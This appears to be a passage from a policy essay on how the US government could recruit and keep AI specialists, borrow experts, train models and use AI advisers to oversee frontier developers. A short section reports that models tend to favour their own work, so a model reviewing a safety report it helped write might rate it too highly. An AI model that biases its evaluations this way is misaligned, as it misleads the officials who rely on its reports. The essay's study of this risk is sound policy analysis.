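The pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Mahmood suggests letting agency heads hire up to 20 AI experts each outside the normal procedures and pay ranges, as the Pentagon already can with a limited number of experts. Twenty people would be a large addition to a center with about 30 staff. But Congress might hesitate to approve salaries of $1.5 million when the president earns $400,000. Colleagues earning a tenth as much might also be less willing to help, and in the American study of service contracts, cooperation among colleagues best predicted how highly an office rated its own work.

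UK AISI's growth shows that a government can recruit good people without matching the companies' pay. Some researchers want to work on public safety, and few other employers could let them examine several companies' unreleased models. But it is unclear how many candidates turned the institute down, or whether it would also appeal to people who train models, since they would have to give up that work.

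The companies' success could make recruitment harder or easier. Anthropic's stock market listing was likely to make its average employee worth more than $40 million (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Federal ethics rules would generally require an employee who joined the government to sell most of that stock, and anyone who left early would lose shares the company had promised but not yet handed over. But a listing makes shares much easier to sell, and a person with $40 million can afford to work for $195,200. A government that made the sale simple might recruit a few very experienced people.

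### Getting people in and keeping them

American agencies can already skip much of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI jobs, under an authority that runs until 2028. Mahmood thinks this makes it easier to choose among candidates but does little to attract them.

Security clearances add a further delay because the government's tests of "covered frontier models" are classified. A top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025. Clearances also generally require citizenship, which rules out many of the field's researchers, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A testing center can give people unclassified work while they wait for clearance, if it has enough to keep them interested.

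Recruits also have to want to stay. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and Arvind Raman, who then became acting director, had been running NIST for only about three weeks, Axios reported. The center's purpose has also changed. When the administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026). Someone who had joined in 2024 to study AI safety might have wondered whether they could still do that work there. Mahmood wants Congress to establish the center by law, partly to protect its mission when administrations change, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to do so in 2026.

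Very high pay does not guarantee that people will stay, either. Kabir reports that one researcher left Meta after a year, despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Because a government should expect to lose people, it should have at least two who understand each important subject, which adds to the cost.

The specialists would also need computing power. Renting 1,000 advanced AI chips at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each would cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISSI's budget. Researchers without enough computing power can read a developer's results but can't repeat the experiments, and they eventually lose the skills the government hired them for. Britain gave its institute priority access to public computing resources. Mahmood reports that American agencies lack enough secure computing for AI, so a government lab with an excellent supercomputer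 may still have nowhere suitable to run a secret test.

### Two-year posts

The main American hiring program, the US Tech Force, is designed to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years at most. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. OPM recruits centrally, and agencies pay the salaries. Managers from the private sector lead the teams, and Mahmood says most large agencies would have teams of 30 to 40 people.

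More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. By May 2026, the government had hired about 200, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, the director of OPM, said the program was "going really well". Hiring sped up in the second half of the year, but the first group was still half its planned size after 11 months.

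Filling in a form to express interest takes almost no effort, so many of the 35,000 may have been unsuitable or not very serious. Even so, a shortage of willing people can't explain why only ten had started by May. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made it hard to hire through the hiring program. His agency temporarily put him on leave afterward.

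Tech Force is likely to help most with specifying and evaluating ordinary purchases. A young software engineer could have told FEMA to write down the faults in its damage-assessment tool, or helped Veterans Affairs set criteria for choosing a vendor. Few people that early in their careers have trained a frontier model, so the program adds little to the government's ability to direct research. The Pentagon's version, War Force, aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Many kinds of engineers fit that description, and most of those recruited would probably build tools for the military.

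Brookings objects that fixed-term hiring will not close the gap, because agencies need permanent technical staff and better careers for them. Employees who dislike a fellow's proposals can wait for the fellow to leave. If 1,000 people joined the program every year and each stayed for two years, half of its 2,000 members would have been there for less than a year. At Veterans Affairs, where an ordinary contract can take two years to award, a fellow who helped write the requirements might leave before the vendor started work.

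Short terms suit frontier AI better than most government work because training methods change quickly. Someone who spends ten years in an agency loses touch with them, while a newcomer from a developer brings recent knowledge. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This could work well if permanent staff retained what each visitor had learned, so that the agency didn't depend on visitors to understand its tests.

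A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). An agency could watch a fellow work for two years before deciding whether to keep them, which reveals more than an interview does. But the best fellows will also have the best outside offers, and the bill wouldn't change the caps on federal pay.

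Visitors bring conflicts of interest too. A fellow who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may be reluctant to write a harsh report about its model. Mahmood's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" would make these conflicts worse, because its members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. A reservist from a bank could safely help an agency choose a chatbot, but one from Google, who would know much more about frontier models, couldn't fairly judge models made by Google or its competitors.

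### Borrowing experts from research centers

The government could instead borrow people from institutions that don't sell AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess models under Executive Order 14409. An FFRDC is a privately run body that works mainly for its government sponsor. The federation's candidates are a national security center run by the nonprofit MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

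Under the plan, these centers would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on the developers for money. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, which should make the extra cost manageable. They can also pay more than the civil service does, though not nearly as much as Anthropic.

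The proposal would help with evaluation, especially of cyberattacks, which several of the centers know well. It would help less with redirecting research, because the centers' staff have little experience training frontier models. Adding another organization could also use up part of the 30 days the government has with each model before its release to trusted partners.

The centers are more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation's main complaint is that the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. But the Center for Communications and Computing has worked mainly for the NSA for decades, and a center that depends on Pentagon contracts may be reluctant to tell a Pentagon agency that its test is wrong. The plan would be stronger if the assessors could report disagreements to someone outside the Pentagon,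 such as a congressional committee.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories could play a similar role. They know more about nuclear weapons than the companies do, which proved useful in the test of Anthropic's classifier. They also have large supercomputers on which their scientists can practice training models, at least on a modest scale. But the nuclear weapons agency has often struggled to supervise the contractors who run its sites. As Bell argued in 1962, any government that relies on borrowed experts needs some of its own to choose the questions and notice weak answers.

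### An AI version of the nuclear industry's inspectors

Industry has the most knowledge to lend the government. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurance company Cowbell, doubted that any agency had the staff to evaluate frontier models as fast as they were improving. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), he suggested a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). AI developers would provide money, people and technical resources, and the government would provide legal authority. This is one executive's remark, not a detailed plan, but INPO's history gives some idea of what would make such a body work.

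American electricity companies founded INPO in 1979, a few months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like because they have worked in one. INPO grades the plants and keeps the grades confidential, so employees can speak fairly openly. Companies still have reason to care about their grades, because their insurer considers them and the chief executives hear about one another's performance.

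INPO has experts from industry, but its influence has depended partly on the government regulator's power to close plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO spent years warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

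An AI version would also rest on developers' interest in one another's safety, because a serious accident at one could bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they could share good methods without losing customers. OpenAI would hardly want a team from Google and Anthropic to study how it trains its next model. The inspectors might have to be retired employees, or see only the safety work and not the training.

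The government's choice is partly between knowledge and independence. A team from the companies would probably notice more than a team from an FFRDC, but would also have more reasons to keep quiet. Developers might agree on a standard that they could all meet easily, and an official with no AI expertise would have trouble telling it from a strict one. A sensible compromise might use industry inspectors to find problems and government specialists to check a sample of their work, though the government would still need specialists of its own to do this.

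### Would a government have to train its own models?

A government doesn't need to train large models to do most testing. NNSA's staff helped design a useful nuclear classifier without knowing how to train one, and UK AISI's testers get past developers' safeguards without having built them. The British nuclear regulator similarly expects an intelligent customer to challenge a contractor's analysis, but doesn't expect it to be able to produce that analysis itself.

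Directing research is harder without that practice. A developer might tell officials that removing some biology papers from the training data would make its next model worse at medicine. Someone who had run a similar experiment on a small model would know what evidence to ask for, such as results from models that differ only in whether they saw those papers. Someone who had only tested finished models might not think to ask for it. One would expect this difference from Cohen and Levinthal's research. At NASA, the engineers who built the first Saturn V stages were better able to check the ones Boeing built.

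Several governments pay for model training, usually for reasons other than supervising developers. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also published its training data and methods. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, $152 million to build open models for science. That November, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to train scientific models with its laboratories' computers and data, under a program called the Genesis Mission.

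These programs are well below the frontier. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and the result by six. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its larger version took about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a level the leading models passed years ago. The Swiss researchers learned how to clean an enormous dataset and keep thousands of chips working together, but they would have learned less about how a leading company trains a model to carry out long tasks on its own, a stage that is very important for today's agents.

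A government could get much of the benefit for less money by starting with an open-weight model. Its staff could download a model such as GLM-5.2, retrain it to refuse fewer military requests, and measure what else changed. The Pentagon could have used that skill in its dispute with Anthropic if its contract had allowed changes to Claude. This practice mainly helps a government redirect a developer's work, because staff learn which changes are easy and which damage the model.

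Public model-building could become a competition for national prestige. Ministers might demand a chatbot to rival ChatGPT, spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one that few people used, and take scarce experts away from testing. If the aim is to supervise developers, the number of officials who can follow an argument about training is a better measure of success than the model's ranking. The Swiss and American programs also mostly employ people at universities, nonprofits and laboratories, so a government would have to move some of them into its own offices or at least be able to call on them quickly.

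Experience can also make officials too sure of themselves. NASA's engineers were knowledgeable, but they overruled their contractor about the air in the Apollo capsule, and the pure oxygen they chose contributed to the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967. A civil servant who had trained one small model might likewise insist on a method that fails in a model a hundred times the size.

### Asking a model for advice

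A government short of specialists could use AI models to do some of their work. A model can read a developer's 300-page safety report in minutes, list tests that seem to be missing, and repeat parts of the analysis. It can explain a technical term to an official who would be embarrassed to ask the company. This could help the government with specifying and evaluating, at very little cost.

High scores on public tests don't show that a model would be good at reviewing reports. GLM-5.2 did well on two public tests but much worse on one that CAISI kept secret, so officials would have to test a model on reports like the ones they need to review.

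A model might also summarize a developer's safety report accurately but miss the most important finding, such as one worrying result among 40 reassuring ones. Models also tend to favor their own output when they compare it with other work, so an agency could not safely have a model choose between the model's analysis and a human expert's.

An agency with no specialists may otherwise have no analysis at all, and even an imperfect AI model could suggest questions to ask the developer. Trusting the model's answers is more dangerous, because even a model that was right 80 percent of the time could badly mislead someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong. Expert officials usually can tell, so they may gain more from AI advice than officials without expertise, who need it most.

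The AI models that could give a government the best advice are made by the companies it wants to judge. If officials asked Claude to review a safety report that Anthropic had written with Claude's help, the model's bias toward its own work could lead it to rate the report too highly. A rival's model would avoid that bias but may share some of Claude's other weaknesses. An open-weight model run on the government's own computers would protect its privacy but probably give worse advice.

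Officials could test an AI adviser by planting errors in a set of old reports and counting how many it found. If it found 16 of 20, its true success rate on errors of that kind would probably lie between 56 and 94 percent, which is a wide range. The test would also not measure how well the adviser catches kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Designing a good set of errors requires the same experts the model was supposed to replace, although a handful could do it for the whole government.

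A dispute with an AI company could also cut the government off from the model it uses for advice. When President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, any office that depended on Claude for technical advice would have lost it just as the government needed to understand Claude better. A company can also change its model from one month to the next, so officials would have to repeat their tests. If the model ran on the company's servers, they would have to trust the company not to read their questions, which might reveal what they did not understand about the contract.

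### Keeping up with automated research

All of these remedies take time. Tech Force took 11 months to put its first 500 people to work, and a top-secret clearance takes about eight months. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple while a new recruit waited for a clearance.

Developers are also handing more of their research to their own models, which could make officials' knowledge go out of date faster. Suppose, for illustration, that half of what a specialist knows about training methods goes out of date every two years. A specialist who came straight from a developer would finish a two-year post with half of that knowledge still current, or a quarter if automation doubled the pace of research. The real rate is unknown and probably varies a lot by subject.

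Some useful knowledge lasts much longer, such as the physics of nuclear weapons and the statistics of a fair test, which do not change when a company automates its laboratory. A government does not need to know how next year's models will work to specify that a model must not help anyone spread a disease. Evaluation is harder to keep current because testers have to write new tasks as models master the old ones, but they can use AI to help write them. Outdated knowledge is the biggest problem for redirecting development, because an official has to understand the latest methods while there is still time to change them.

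Automation might narrow the gap. If a model proposes an experiment, runs it and recommends the next step, the company's own researchers may not fully understand why it made those choices. They and the officials would then both depend on the model's explanation. The company would still have the advantage, because it has the records of every experiment and often a better model than any the public can use. Officials could ask for both, but they would need enough computing power and skill to use them.

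Government specialists would learn about training runs sooner if some of them worked inside the companies, as Rickover's representatives did in his contractors' plants. A few at each frontier developer could follow runs as they happened and warn colleagues in time to question the next one. The companies would worry about their secrets, and the specialists might come to sympathize with the people they worked with. Rickover also had many engineers at headquarters who could tell when one of his representatives had missed something.
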